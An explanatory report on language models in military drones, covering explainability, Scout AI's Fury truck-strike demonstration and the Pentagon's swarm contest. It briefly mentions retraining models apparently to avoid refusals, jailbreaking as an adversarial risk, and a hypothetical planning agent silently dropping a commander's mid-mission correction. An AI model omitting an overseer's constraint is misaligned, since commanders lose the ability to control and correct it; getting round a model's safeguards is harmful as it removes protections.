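# Generative AI in Military Uncrewed Systems and the Demand for Explainable Decisions

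## What generative models do in uncrewed systems, and what an explanation is

An uncrewed system is an aircraft, ground vehicle or boat with no person aboard. A remote pilot may control it throughout, or it may carry out part or all of a mission on its own. Armed forces and their suppliers have begun to put generative models into these vehicles and the software that directs them. A generative model is a program that learns patterns from a large body of data and produces new content, such as text, images, computer code or a series of actions for a robot. The best-known kind is the language model, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many language models now also take images as input.

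A language model could let a soldier give a drone orders in ordinary words. But defence policy calls for systems that behave predictably and whose actions people can understand and account for. A language model can give different answers to the same request, and it can offer reasons that played no part in producing its answer. How serious these problems are depends on what the model is used for and why someone needs an explanation.

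### How a drone flies without a learned model

A drone can fly a whole mission without machine learning. The documentation for PX4, an open-source autopilot, describes how it does this. An estimator combines sensor readings into a best guess of the vehicle's state, such as its tilt and position. A controller compares that guess with a target value and computes a correction. A mixer then turns the correction into commands for each motor and keeps them within limits.

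The controllers are nested. In the scheme for multi-rotor drones in PX4's *Controller Diagrams*, an error in position produces a commanded velocity, an error in velocity produces a thrust and a tilt, and an error in tilt produces a rate of rotation. The outermost step is one multiplication:

commanded velocity = gain × (target position − estimated position)

with a cap at a set maximum speed. If the gain is one per second, a drone three metres short of its target gets a command of three metres per second, and a drone three hundred metres short gets the cap. The inner steps have more terms, but an engineer can write every one of them down.

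The level above the controllers is the mission, a list of commands such as take off, go to this point, wait, take a picture, return and land. An operator usually draws up the list at a ground station and uploads it before launch, as PX4's *Mission Mode (Multicopter)* describes. The software then checks the list and won't start the mission if an item conflicts with a geofence (a boundary on the map that the vehicle must not cross), or if the settings require a landing command and the list has none. PX4 plans only one kind of path between waypoints, a straight line with rounded corners. Operators also choose in advance what the drone does if it loses the radio link, such as hover or return.

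Anyone who can read the list therefore knows where the drone will try to go, allowing for wind and positioning errors. But the drone cannot respond to anything the plan leaves out. If the lorry the operator wanted to photograph has driven off, the drone photographs an empty road. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of drones that follow instructions in ordinary language, describes the same trade-off in older pipelines, which are easy to interpret but adapt poorly when the surroundings change.

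### Recognisers, language models and models that steer

Some weapons already carry narrow learned software, such as image recognisers, which mark where an object of a known type appears in camera frames. A recogniser does not take orders or write plans. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) discusses such software as "last mile" autonomy, where it handles the final approach to a target within limits that operators have already set, or takes over when jamming cuts the radio link. One example is the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose software reportedly learned from more than 800,000 image frames. Wood, Robbins and colleagues calculate that these would make less than ten hours of film, and they ask whether that is enough. The comparison is a little harsh, since varied stills teach more than continuous footage and, as they grant, the developers probably chose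 the frames with care. Still, error rates are the right thing to ask about with a recogniser, and it has so few kinds of output that testers can go a fair way towards measuring them.

Full autonomy does not require a generative model either. Wood and colleagues also describe Centaur, software from the German firm Helsing that flew a Saab Gripen fighter in a test against a piloted one, with a human aboard to supervise. Centaur was trained with reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a score, and it does not need language.

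A language model works differently from all of these. Vasankari and Koski (2025) explain in *GenAI in the Military* that, at each step, the model assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. The surrounding software picks one, usually partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats the step. This procedure doesn't check the result against the world, and such models are prone to "hallucination", which means producing false statements in fluent prose. For example, a flight plan written by such a model can include a waypoint over the wrong bridge.

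A vision-language-action model maps camera images and an instruction directly to actions a robot can execute, without a written plan. Some of these models produce actions as tokens, one after another, as a language model produces words. Others generate short stretches of continuous motion all at once, according to *UAV-Flow++* (2026).

*AerialVLA* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a civilian model that flies a single drone. At each step, the model receives one image combining the forward and downward camera views, a rough bearing such as "to your right", and a description of the object to find, such as a blue and white car among rocks. It outputs three whole numbers from 0 to 98, which fixed arithmetic converts into a forward movement of up to five metres, a climb or descent of up to five metres, and a turn. If the second and third numbers are both 49, the drone stays level and does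 not turn. The model ends the flight by outputting the word LAND. A conventional flight controller keeps the aircraft stable. Each step took 0.38 seconds on a desktop graphics card, long enough for PX4's motion sensors to produce about 95 readings.

In simulation, the model ended within 20 metres of the target in 48% of flights over maps it had seen in training and in 38% over new ones. The 38% is well above the 11% of the best earlier system in the comparison, but human pilots reached about 95% on the training maps. The format of the output is a bigger obstacle to explanation than the success rate. A mission list shows the whole intended route in advance, whereas here a reviewer has only a picture, a sentence and three numbers. Because the model keeps no memory of earlier steps, there is no plan to inspect. *Fly as Instructed* (2026) reports that such models can rely on visual shortcuts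 when the requested motion changes, so the instruction may not be what determines the motion. A drone that has learned to approach buildings might keep approaching one after an instruction to circle it.

### Boulanin's map of uses and risks

In April 2025, Vincent Boulanin, who directs the AI governance programme at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), wrote a policy note for an expert commission that the Dutch government had launched on military AI. The note, *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, 2025), groups what generative AI might add to weapons into perception, human-machine interaction and adaptiveness.

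Boulanin lists two abilities under perception. A generative model can produce training images, such as vehicles in poor light, for recognition systems whose developers lack real ones. A model that handles both images and text can also describe how the things in a scene relate to one another. For example, if it is shown people running towards an object, it can suggest why. The typical failure occurs when nobody catches faulty or skewed artificial images. These distort what the weapon recognises in ways that are hard to foresee, so that it mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. Boulanin adds that computer-vision researchers disagree about whether artificial training data helps at all.

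In human-machine interaction, a generative model mainly turns a spoken or written order into code that a robot can run. The model may misread the order. For example, a commander might tell a group of vehicles to watch a border, and the resulting plan might send them across it.

Boulanin uses "adaptiveness" to mean the ability to change course when something unexpected happens. Designers of older systems had to anticipate each situation, whereas a generative model could draw on general knowledge and compare possible outcomes. A ground vehicle whose road is blocked, for example, would work out another route. That route may serve the stated goal but break a restriction that the commander took for granted. This failure complicates oversight because it arises after the commander has approved the original plan.

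All these failures fall under what Boulanin calls accidental risk, which also includes human error, such as using a system in settings it was not designed for. Misuse and adversarial risk covers deliberate interference, such as an enemy tampering with training data or "jailbreaking" a model with inputs that bypass its restrictions. Structural risk can arise even without a malfunction. Commanders may become more distant from the battlefield, fighting may move too fast for them to exercise judgement, and responsibility for a result may become hard to assign.

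Boulanin concluded that the risks outweighed the benefits at the time. He expected generative models to be adopted first in navigation and maintenance. He thought military reliability standards would keep them out of critical functions in the near term, unless rivalry between states or commercial pressure pushed adoption ahead of the evidence. His example of a new reasoning model was OpenAI's o1, so his comments on raw performance are out of date. His comments on testing have dated less. He found no formal method for establishing how reliable such a model is, and trials cannot cover every situation it will meet, so a higher average score does not solve the problem.

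### Four places for a model between commander and motors

Wood and colleagues complain that people arguing about "military AI" lump together systems with different problems, and so apply a good criticism of one system to another that it does not fit. Discussions of generative models need the same care, because what people can check depends heavily on where in the system the model is used.

A model that advises staff summarises reports, drafts documents or lists options for an officer to read, and has no connection to a vehicle. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, questioned Microsoft's Copilot about military uses of large language models. Copilot summarised a handbook and a mission report well, but when they repeated one conversation on another day, its suggestions changed for no apparent reason. They call this inconsistency a major concern.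 An officer can always discard a bad summary, but Wood and colleagues warn that this protection weakens when the advice is a list of recommended targets, because the way a system presents its recommendations can incline people to accept them.

A model that translates orders turns a sentence into a plan or code, so the user no longer has to construct waypoints by hand. If the output is an ordinary mission list, the old safeguards still work. A person can check the route on a map, and PX4 would reject a list that conflicts with a geofence, though it would accept a valid route to the wrong destination.

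An orchestrator is software that plans for a group of vehicles by turning one commander's instruction into separate tasks and tracking their progress. In one of the research designs Chen and colleagues list, a language model plans for the swarm and a separate safety filter checks its plans. In another, a language model divides up the task and other learned software carries out the parts. A commander can approve the first set of task assignments, but approving each revision as vehicles drop out or find something takes more attention as the group grows. Wood and colleagues worry that the "reasoning" of any kind of swarm may be so alien that people can neither supervise it live nor reconstruct it later. An orchestrator built on a language model may be easier to follow than other swarm software, because it can at least give its task assignments as text.

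A model that steers one vehicle, like AerialVLA, issues a new command several times in a few seconds. Nobody can approve those commands one by one, so human control has to come from limits set around the model beforehand. (Whether a large model fits on the vehicle's own computer is a separate engineering problem.)

Developers can layer models in these positions within one system. A commander may then approve a sentence at the top layer while models in lower layers turn it into tasks, routes and turns that the commander never sees.

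### One reconnaissance order and six terms

Researchers have not agreed on a vocabulary for explanation. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018), which had US Army sponsorship, calls the terminology "far from settled". *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) treats explainability and interpretability as synonyms, while *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) distinguishes them. The distinction is useful, as an example that doesn't involve weapons shows.

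Suppose an officer types, "Photograph the north bridge and keep away from the village." A language model produces a mission list that routes the drone to the east, with a note that this route avoids the village. The officer approves the list, and the drone flies the mission and returns the pictures.

A system is *interpretable* if it is simple enough for an experienced user to understand both its output and the process that produced it. The mission list and the autopilot that carries it out are interpretable, but the language model is not, because nobody can follow a calculation over billions of learned numbers.

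*Explainability* is the degree to which the people concerned can get an understandable account of why a system produced an output. The note about the village is such an account. The 2024 review of autonomous driving points out that this kind of explanation is an extra output, so it may not reflect what caused the decision.

That gap concerns *faithfulness*, or whether the stated explanation matches what caused the output. The officer could test it by deleting the village from the order and resubmitting it several times, because one run proves little. If the route still swings east every time, something else caused the turn, perhaps an old flight plan among the documents the model received. The note would then be unfaithful even though the route does avoid the village.

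*Traceability* is the ability to reconstruct afterwards which data, model version, inputs and human approvals led to an action. *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) calls for thorough documentation of data, labelling, algorithms and decisions. The 2024 driving review has a much stricter standard, which requires that an outside auditor be able to follow the full causal chain from input to output. An army could meet the documentation standard for the bridge flight with a good log of the order, the map, the model version and the officer's approval, but the log would not show why the model chose east. A decision can also be explainable without being traceable. If a pilot flies the drone by hand and keeps no records, the pilot can explain the route, but an investigator a year later would have no records from which to reconstruct the decision.

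The last pair of terms causes the most confusion. A system has *determinism* if the same input always gives the same output. *Predictability* is the degree to which a trained person can foresee what the system will do in given conditions. Suppose the officer submits the order twice and gets an eastern route and then a western one. The model is non-deterministic, but if every route it produces reaches the bridge and stays clear of the village, the officer can predict everything that matters about the flight. Now suppose engineers remove the element of chance, so that identical words always give an identical route, but typing "avoid" instead of "keep away from" sends the drone over the village. That model is deterministic, but an officer would be unwise to rely on it. A geofence around the village would improve predictability more than removing chance, because it rules out routes over the village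 whatever the wording.

### Explanations before, during and after a flight

United States policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Boulanin cites a 2021 SIPRI study which found that using such weapons in line with the laws of war depends on people being able to foresee the weapon's effects, operate it within the rules, and trace its behaviour and effects back to the humans responsible. These abilities fall fairly naturally before, during and after use, although Boulanin does not present them as a sequence. The people who need an explanation also change between these stages, whatever duties particular states impose.

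Before use, testers and lawyers need to know how the system behaves in general. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* calls this a global explanation, whereas a local explanation covers a single output. For the reconnaissance drone, a global explanation would include the share of several thousand test orders that produced a route over a village, the conditions under which that share rose, and the limits within which the figures hold. The figures may no longer hold after a model update, so Boulanin recommends a validation process that developers can repeat after every significant change.

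An operator has perhaps half a minute to judge one plan. The useful explanation is a route drawn on a map, with a mark where the model's interpretation of the order is doubtful. The system's average performance in testing gives little help in judging that particular plan. A long written rationale may do harm if it is persuasive but does not reflect how the model produced the plan.

Investigators come last and have more time. They have to establish whether the order was ambiguous, whether the map was out of date, who approved the plan, and whether the model that ran was the one that passed the tests. They need tamper-proof records of the inputs, the model version and the approvals. The note that reassured the officer helps them establish what the officer saw, but it is weak evidence of what the model did.

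*Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (2019) proposes a single layered "explanation object" from which all these people could unpack what they need. It lists six kinds of recipient, including a system's creators, its operators, the people its decisions affect, and examiners such as auditors. The bottom layer ties the explanation to the model's internal states, to show that the system "did the thing *right*". The layer above gives a justification, to show that it "did the *right* thing". Using a single object is sensible and would keep the operator's version consistent with the investigator's, though each recipient would still need different information. With a large language model, the bottom layer is the hard one to build, since even the developers struggle to explain why their models behave as they do. Without that layer, the justification is not tied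 to what happened inside the model.

Much of the material an investigator needs must also be recorded before anything goes wrong. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) includes monitoring, auditing and logging in its principle of traceability and applies it to designers and developers as well as operators. If the bridge drone's developers did not arrange to store the model version with each flight plan, an investigator cannot recover it from the photographs.

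## Scout AI's Fury: language models directing armed drones in a field demonstration

In February 2026, Scout AI, a company in Sunnyvale, California, publicised a demonstration in which its Fury system used language models to plan and direct a drone strike on a truck. A commander's order passes through models at more than one level before any vehicle moves, so Fury combines several uses of language models that are easier to judge separately.

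Chief executive Colby Adcock and chief technology officer Collin Otis founded Scout AI in 2024. The company had a prototype ground vehicle and a prototype drone running on Fury in the Santa Cruz Mountains by the time of its first public funding round, which Defense One covered in *Robot maker emerges from stealth with $15M in seed capital*.

### From one instruction to a destroyed truck

Most public information about the test comes from the company. Scout AI (2026) described it in a press release on 18 February and published a film of it. TechSpot gave a fuller account of the models, based on what Adcock told WIRED.

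The commander gave a single instruction in plain English. According to TechEBlog's *Scout AI Fury Agentic Battlefield*, it was roughly to send a vehicle to a certain spot and launch drones against a particular target. A model with more than 100 billion parameters (learned numbers) drew up a plan and divided the work. Smaller models, with around 10 billion parameters each, ran on the ground vehicle and the drones and passed commands to the software that drove and flew them. Within minutes, the ground vehicle reached its waypoint and released its drones. One of them flew to the target, an unarmed truck set up for the test, and destroyed it with an explosive charge.

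Accounts differ on how many machines took part. Scout AI counts one ground vehicle and "multiple" drones, while TechEBlog reports two armed drones. NextGen Defense, describing the company's film, reports several ground vehicles moving into hidden positions. The company's count is probably right. NextGen Defense also reports that a second drone watched the strike and then generated the report.

It is less clear whether the language models controlled the vehicles' movements directly. At the time of its first funding round, the company described Fury as a system that sends motor commands to vehicles in real time. In the February release, the orchestrator instead reads each vehicle's documentation and writes instructions in a format the vehicle already accepts, leaving its flight controller unchanged. Both descriptions could be true of different layers of the system. A reviewer can see the drone's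 destination on a map if the model on board sends it to an ordinary autopilot, but has no route to review if the model issues a stream of small movements, as the civilian AerialVLA model does.

Adcock told WIRED that Scout AI retrains the kind of large model that civilian companies use for mission planning and perception. One reason may be that the civilian versions refuse military orders. Defense One (2026) reported on a paper in which agents built from the best-known language models rejected about 98 percent of military commanders' orders. However, a retrained model would need to be validated again.

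### What the commander approved

According to Scout AI's February release, Fury submits its plan to the commander, who approves it before anything moves. TechSpot reported that the system carried out the "kill sequence without real-time human intervention". These statements can both be true, because a person could have approved the plan at the start and made no further decision while software chose each later step up to the explosion.

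None of the written accounts reproduces the plan, so its level of detail is unknown. Approval of such a plan would normally cover the target as the commander described it, the vehicles to send and the rough order of events. It could not confirm that a particular object in a drone's camera view was the truck in the order, because no drone had found the truck yet. The company says that once a drone identifies the target, Fury redirects the other machines, changes their tasks and "autonomously sequences follow-on actions". Software therefore matched the description to the object, and probably chose which drone would strike and when. Whether a person or software made that match matters because selecting the target is part of what makes a weapon autonomous under United States policy (Directive 3000.09).

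Suppose the commander approves a plan to strike a truck in a clearing. Ten minutes later a farmer parks a similar truck beside it, or someone walks up to the target to look at the engine. The plan still looks sensible. If the commander's approval of the plan is all the drone needs, the strike goes ahead unless the software detects the change or a supervisor happens to be watching and stops the drone. If the commander has to approve each strike, the drone sends back a picture and waits for a decision.

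A demonstration at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October 2026 involved a decision of the second kind. Campbell and Slayton (2026), in *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets*, describe four ground vehicles from a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. One climbed a hill and stopped when it spotted a possible target, and two others moved up in support before a simulated strike. After the search, an operator could review what the vehicles had found and then decide whether to launch an explosive drone.

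Scout AI also says that Fury keeps a human operator "in the loop for supervision". Writers on autonomous weapons usually use "in the loop" when a system must wait for a person's decision, and "on the loop" when a person watches and can step in. The company's phrase mixes the two, and could describe either an operator with a working stop button or one who could only watch. Even with a stop button, the operator would have had little time to use it, since TechSpot reports that the drone was cleared to detonate seconds after the vehicle directed it towards the truck.

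In an April funding announcement, Scout AI (2026) called the same event a "fully autonomous, end-to-end strike mission executed by AI agents" and did not mention the commander's approval described in its February release. The two accounts are consistent if the mission began after that approval. NextGen Defense writes that Fury itself "verifies mission plans", although the company assigned that check to a person.

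Approving only the plan is reasonable to the extent that armies already accept a gap between approval and effect. A commander who orders artillery fire cannot call back a shell when a lorry pulls up, and officers routinely approve plans that soldiers then adapt. With Fury, however, the plan itself can change after approval. Scout AI says the orchestrator adjusts the plan as the situation develops and sends out "updated intent", but it does not say whether a changed plan goes back to the commander. A commander hardly needs to approve a detour round a hill but does need to approve a switch to a different truck, so someone has to decide in advance which changes require approval.

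Approving every strike also requires a radio link that survives jamming and an operator with attention to spare for each drone. Scout AI advertises Fury as able to work with poor communications and to let one person command many machines, but both advantages shrink if each drone has to wait for approval. An operator who has only a few seconds to respond to a picture already labelled as the target may just agree, so a second approval is useful only if the operator has the time and information to refuse.

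The company says the orchestrator enforces "operational authorities", along with timing, priorities and mission phases, which is the nearest thing to a limit on the software. This could mean that separate, fixed rules block a strike unless certain conditions hold, or that the planning model has instructions to respect those conditions and usually does. Fixed rules would be a much stronger safeguard because they would still work if the model misread the order. TechSpot's phrase "computational clearance" is ambiguous in the same way about what released the charge.

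### The records such a mission could leave

Fury's orchestrator gives each vehicle its task in ordinary language, so an investigator reconstructing a mission could read the messages. Scout AI also has some tools for such a reconstruction. Its engineers dictate notes during field tests, and Flaherty reports in *Swarm control* that they use software from Nominal to store the transcripts and synchronize them with the video and telemetry (the readings a vehicle sends back about its position and condition). The notes record what people saw the machines do, which helps engineers find faults but does not explain a model's choices.

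A full record of the truck mission might include the following.

| Step | Record that could exist | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The commander's words and the time | Restrictions the commander took for granted |
| Plan | The written plan, each revision and each approval | Why the model chose this plan, and how closely the commander read it |
| Task assignments | The messages from the planning model to the models on the vehicles | Why the planning model wrote them |
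| Finding the truck | The drone's video and its model's outputs | Which features of the picture led the model to choose this truck |
| Strike | The time of the go-ahead, and whether a person, a fixed rule or a model gave it | Whether a supervisor could have judged the picture in time |
| Damage assessment | The report and the second drone's video | Whether the report repeats an earlier mistake about the target |

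The messages between models are the most useful of these for an investigator. A task message has a direct effect because the model on the drone acts on it, unlike a rationale that a model writes for its own plan. If the message named the wrong truck, the investigator has found at least part of the cause. It would still be unclear why the planning model wrote that message, but engineers who had kept the exact model version could resend the order with small changes and see whether the mistake recurred.

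The investigator would have much less evidence about how the model identified the target: a stretch of video and the model's output, perhaps with a sentence such as "target vehicle located". The video would show whether the model was right, but not whether it relied on the truck's shape, colour or position in the clearing, so it would not help much in predicting what the model would do with another truck. The strike also destroys the drone, and with it the best evidence about the identification, unless the drone has already transmitted its video and the model's outputs. This loss is most likely when jamming has cut the link.

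The damage assessment (a report on what a strike hit and how badly) may also be misleading. If Fury picks the wrong truck and then reports that it has destroyed "the target", the report is right about the damage but wrong that the truck was the target. A person could catch this by comparing the second drone's video with the original order, but a report that relies on the earlier identification would repeat the error.

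Scout AI has released a film of the demonstration and a description of the sequence. None of the accounts says whether the company kept the messages between the models, logged the model versions or recorded any change to the approved plan.

### How much one success proves

The demonstration shows that the parts can work together on real hardware outdoors, which a simulation cannot show. Scout AI says it ran the mission without scripted control, computer-generated images or manual operation. But a team can rehearse even an unscripted mission many times, and none of the accounts gives the number of attempts or failures, or describes how closely the test site resembled a place with civilian traffic and an enemy trying to interfere.

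Without the number of attempts, one success says very little about reliability. If a system succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A system that succeeded 48% of the time, as AerialVLA did over familiar maps, would have a 93% chance of producing at least one successful mission to film in four attempts. Nothing suggests that Fury has the same success rate or that Scout AI needed four attempts, but viewers could not tell from the film. Even if the company made only one attempt, a system that fails half the time would succeed on its first attempt about half the time. To have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 missions in a row without a failure, and the result would apply only to conditions like those of the tests.

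Otis told TechSpot's source that Scout AI designed the software to operate under defined rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may use weapons), and the company says its safeguards follow United States defence protocols and the Geneva Conventions. These claims are about design, and nobody outside the company has published a test of them. In the April announcement, Otis said that the military had waited years for "true, one-to-many autonomy" and that "Fury finally delivers it". According to TechSpot, the company estimated around the time of the demonstration that Fury needed at least another year of development before it was ready to deploy.

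Independent critics have had little evidence beyond the film. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor and former Pentagon official, thinks the United States has to use AI in defence to stay competitive. TechSpot reports that he also doubts how well anyone can verify that such models behave reliably and securely, given that civilian models sometimes fail at simpler jobs such as online shopping. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* imagines the system fabricating a plan and carrying it out while its commander shouts at it to stop. It also recalls that the Soviet army trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks but used Soviet tanks for the training, and the first deployment ended in disaster. The comparison is flippant but fair, because a model that has learned to find trucks on a Californian test range may rely on features of that range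 and fail elsewhere.

Researchers who study military AI agents in general, and whose work Defense One covered, raise a more specific worry. "A waypoint-following drone cannot misinterpret an instruction," they write, but an agent can, and it can also absorb a correction without its overseers noticing that anything has gone wrong. In a layered system like Fury, a commander might add halfway through a mission that the drones must stay west of a road. The planning model might acknowledge this but omit it from its message to one drone. The commander would see the acknowledgment, and would learn of the failure only by watching that drone's track or reading the message it received.

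### Contracts and later tests

Investors have been less hesitant than critics. Washington Technology's *Scout AI fetches $100M in Series A capital* (2026) reported the April funding round and said the company had 34 employees. Scout AI says it won $11 million in Pentagon contracts in its first year. TechSpot counted four contracts and said the company was competing for another that involved controlling a swarm of drones.

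Scout AI's best-documented contract is for driving ground vehicles. In August 2025 the Army chose Scout AI and two rivals, Forterra and Overland AI, to fit their software to its Infantry Squad Vehicles, which are light troop carriers. Scout AI (2025) announced a "major contract" that could lead to purchases of up to $150 million after 16 months. The Army's own notice, *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* (John, 2025), lists a combined value of about $15.5 million for all three agreements, so most of the $150 million depended on later decisions.

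The Army planned to have soldiers evaluate the prototypes in May 2026, partly to "assess the reliability of commercial autonomy". This would have provided an outside check that the truck demonstration lacked. But within months the Army dropped its plan to use those vehicles and said it would let the companies choose their own (Breaking Defense, 2026). It has since arranged for several companies to test their software on the same type of off-road vehicle, for what one official called "a true head-to-head comparison". These tests could produce failure rates that outsiders can use, at least for driving, but they would not show how often Fury picks the right truck.

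## The Pentagon's drone-swarm contest and the limits AI companies set

Five weeks before Scout AI publicised its truck strike, the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in a contest for software that would do the same job as Fury's orchestrator. Several companies behind well-known language models entered the contest or provided their technology to entrants. Some of them also limited how the armed forces could use their models. One of these, Anthropic, was already arguing with the Pentagon about its limits, and the dispute soon reached two federal courts.

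### What entrants had to build

The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator prize challenge with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group on 13 January 2026. The launch notice, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), calls for software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions machines can carry out. The software must work with vehicles from any maker. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted commanders to give their goals, limits, timing and priorities in plain language, without "clicking through menus or programming behaviors".

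Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* describes Donovan's group as essentially a new name for Replicator, a programme to buy thousands of small autonomous drones quickly, which missed an important delivery goal. Ukrainian units assign a soldier to fly each drone, but American commanders can't spare that many soldiers, even if they have enough drones. Earlier Navy trials tackled easier problems, one using about a dozen boats in very simple manoeuvres and another using choreographed flight.

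Companies had until 25 January to apply. The sponsors would choose entrants once, before the first of several "sprints" (short rounds of work on increasingly hard parts of the problem), and a company that failed a sprint would be eliminated. Emil Michael, then the unit's acting director, said entrants would work alongside military operators and successful ones would move immediately into follow-on contracts. According to an AI CERTs article, the whole contest would last roughly six months.

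The notice does not define success in a sprint or specify whether the software must read an order back for confirmation or keep a log. The nearest thing to a requirement for explanation is Donovan's remark that the human must always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". AI Spectrum India describes the desired output as "valid, logged, auditable commands", but that phrase is not in the notice. The formal solicitation may have been stricter.

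Donovan's aim would be a good criterion if it came with a test. Showing the "what" is easier than explaining the "why", because software can display each vehicle's task on a map, but a language model's stated reason may not reflect how it reached its decision. One workable test would be to have operators give an order and predict what each vehicle will do next, then measure how often they are right. A contest that scored only completed missions could reward software that usually succeeds but that its operators can't predict. Donovan also wanted "increased speed and tempo", which conflicts with this aim because a commander needs time to answer each question from the software.

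The sponsors do not appear to have announced winners or test results since. The Pentagon has disclosed much more about Drone Dominance, a separate contest for cheap drones. Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (2026) reports a leaderboard whose rankings determine how many drones the Pentagon buys. Based on the latest results, the Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros Technologies and 8,000 from Perennial Autonomy. The rankings don't measure how language models perform. Neros says its drone can fly itself to a target that an operator has selected, so the operator has already made the choice that an orchestrator might have to interpret. But Drone Dominance does show that the Pentagon can publish comparative results for military drones.

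### What each company offered

OpenAI had the most narrowly described role. It partnered with two defence companies that the Pentagon had selected to compete, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter, speaking anonymously, said OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions. It would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. They were describing a plan, so OpenAI's technology may have had a different role in the finished software.

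Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google got through the selection but told the government on 11 February that it would take no further part. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records seen by Bloomberg. The timing suggests that the review contributed to the decision, though there may have been other reasons.

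SpaceX reportedly made a pitch too, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. The role of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is less certain. Musk was one of more than 1,000 people who signed a 2015 open letter urging the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, submitted a proposal while still negotiating with the Pentagon over the company's limits, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). The proposal can be reconciled with Anthropic's refusal to allow its models in lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and he objected that current models aren't reliable enough to power them. An orchestrator can also assign searches and patrols while leaving any use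 of force to a person.

That separation would have been hard to maintain, though. Michael Dodd, then the Defense Innovation Unit's acting deputy director, said at the launch that the contest's software would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness" of autonomous systems. A company that entered could hardly expect its model to be used only for unarmed reconnaissance. Whether Anthropic's bid complied with the company's own rule would have depended on at what point it required a human decision.

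### An order with four gaps

An order for a flood rescue shows why OpenAI's reported role might not leave every decision to the commander, even though it sounds as if it would.

Suppose an officer has eight drones, four flooded villages to check and one hour of daylight left. Checking a village takes one drone 40 minutes, including the flight there. The officer says, "Send two drones to check the villages before dark, worst hit first, and keep clear of the hospital." The drones' software needs an ordered list of villages, a number of drones for each, a minimum distance from the hospital in metres and a deadline. The model has to produce all of these from the officer's sentence, which gives none of them exactly.

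"Two drones" could mean two in total or two for each village. If it means two in total, each drone finishes one village and runs out of daylight during its next, so only two of the four villages get a complete check. If it means two for each village, all eight drones take off and check every village, but the officer has none left for anything else.

The model might rank the "worst hit" villages by depth of water or by the number of people cut off. With only two drones flying, the ranking determines which villages anyone sees before morning. A village 600 metres from the hospital stays on the list if "keep clear" means at least 100 metres away, but not if it means at least one kilometre. "Before dark" might be a deadline for finishing the checks or only for starting them.

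Suppose the model resolves each of these four gaps as the officer meant 95% of the time, and that its mistakes are independent. The chance that it gets the whole order right is:

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

So roughly one order in five would contain something the officer did not intend, although the model is right 95% of the time on each point. The vehicles' software would detect no fault in these plans, because each would contain real villages, sensible distances and a valid deadline.

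The model in this example stays within the role that Bloomberg's sources described. It doesn't fly drones or identify anything in pictures, but it still influences who gets help first. In an armed swarm, the same kind of gap could affect where other software looks for targets, even if the translating model has no authority over targets.

But staff officers and radio operators turn loose orders into exact ones every day, and armies don't normally say that they have taken over command. Translation is also easier to test than open-ended planning. Testers can write thousands of orders, have experienced officers agree on the correct instructions for each, and count the model's errors. Restricting a model to translation therefore removes some risks, such as the model changing the plan halfway through a flight.

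The comparison with a staff officer works only if the model asks when an instruction is unclear, as a good staff officer would. The software could leave "worst hit" blank and let the officer choose between the two rankings. If it asked about everything, though, the commander would be back to using the menus that Donovan wanted to abolish. A sensible rule would be to work out the plan under each plausible reading and ask only when the plans differ in a way that matters. Here, the software can choose between 100 and 150 metres from the hospital and display its choice, because the difference doesn't change the plan, but the officer has to choose between the two pairs of villages.

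The log should then contain the recording, the transcript, the exact instructions, a mark on every value the model supplied, and the officer's answer. Without those marks, an investigator who saw a precise order might assume the officer had given it.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

The Pentagon and Anthropic worked together before they fell out. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The order also records that Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

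In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them and kept two. For three months, Amodei exchanged draft contract language by email with Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

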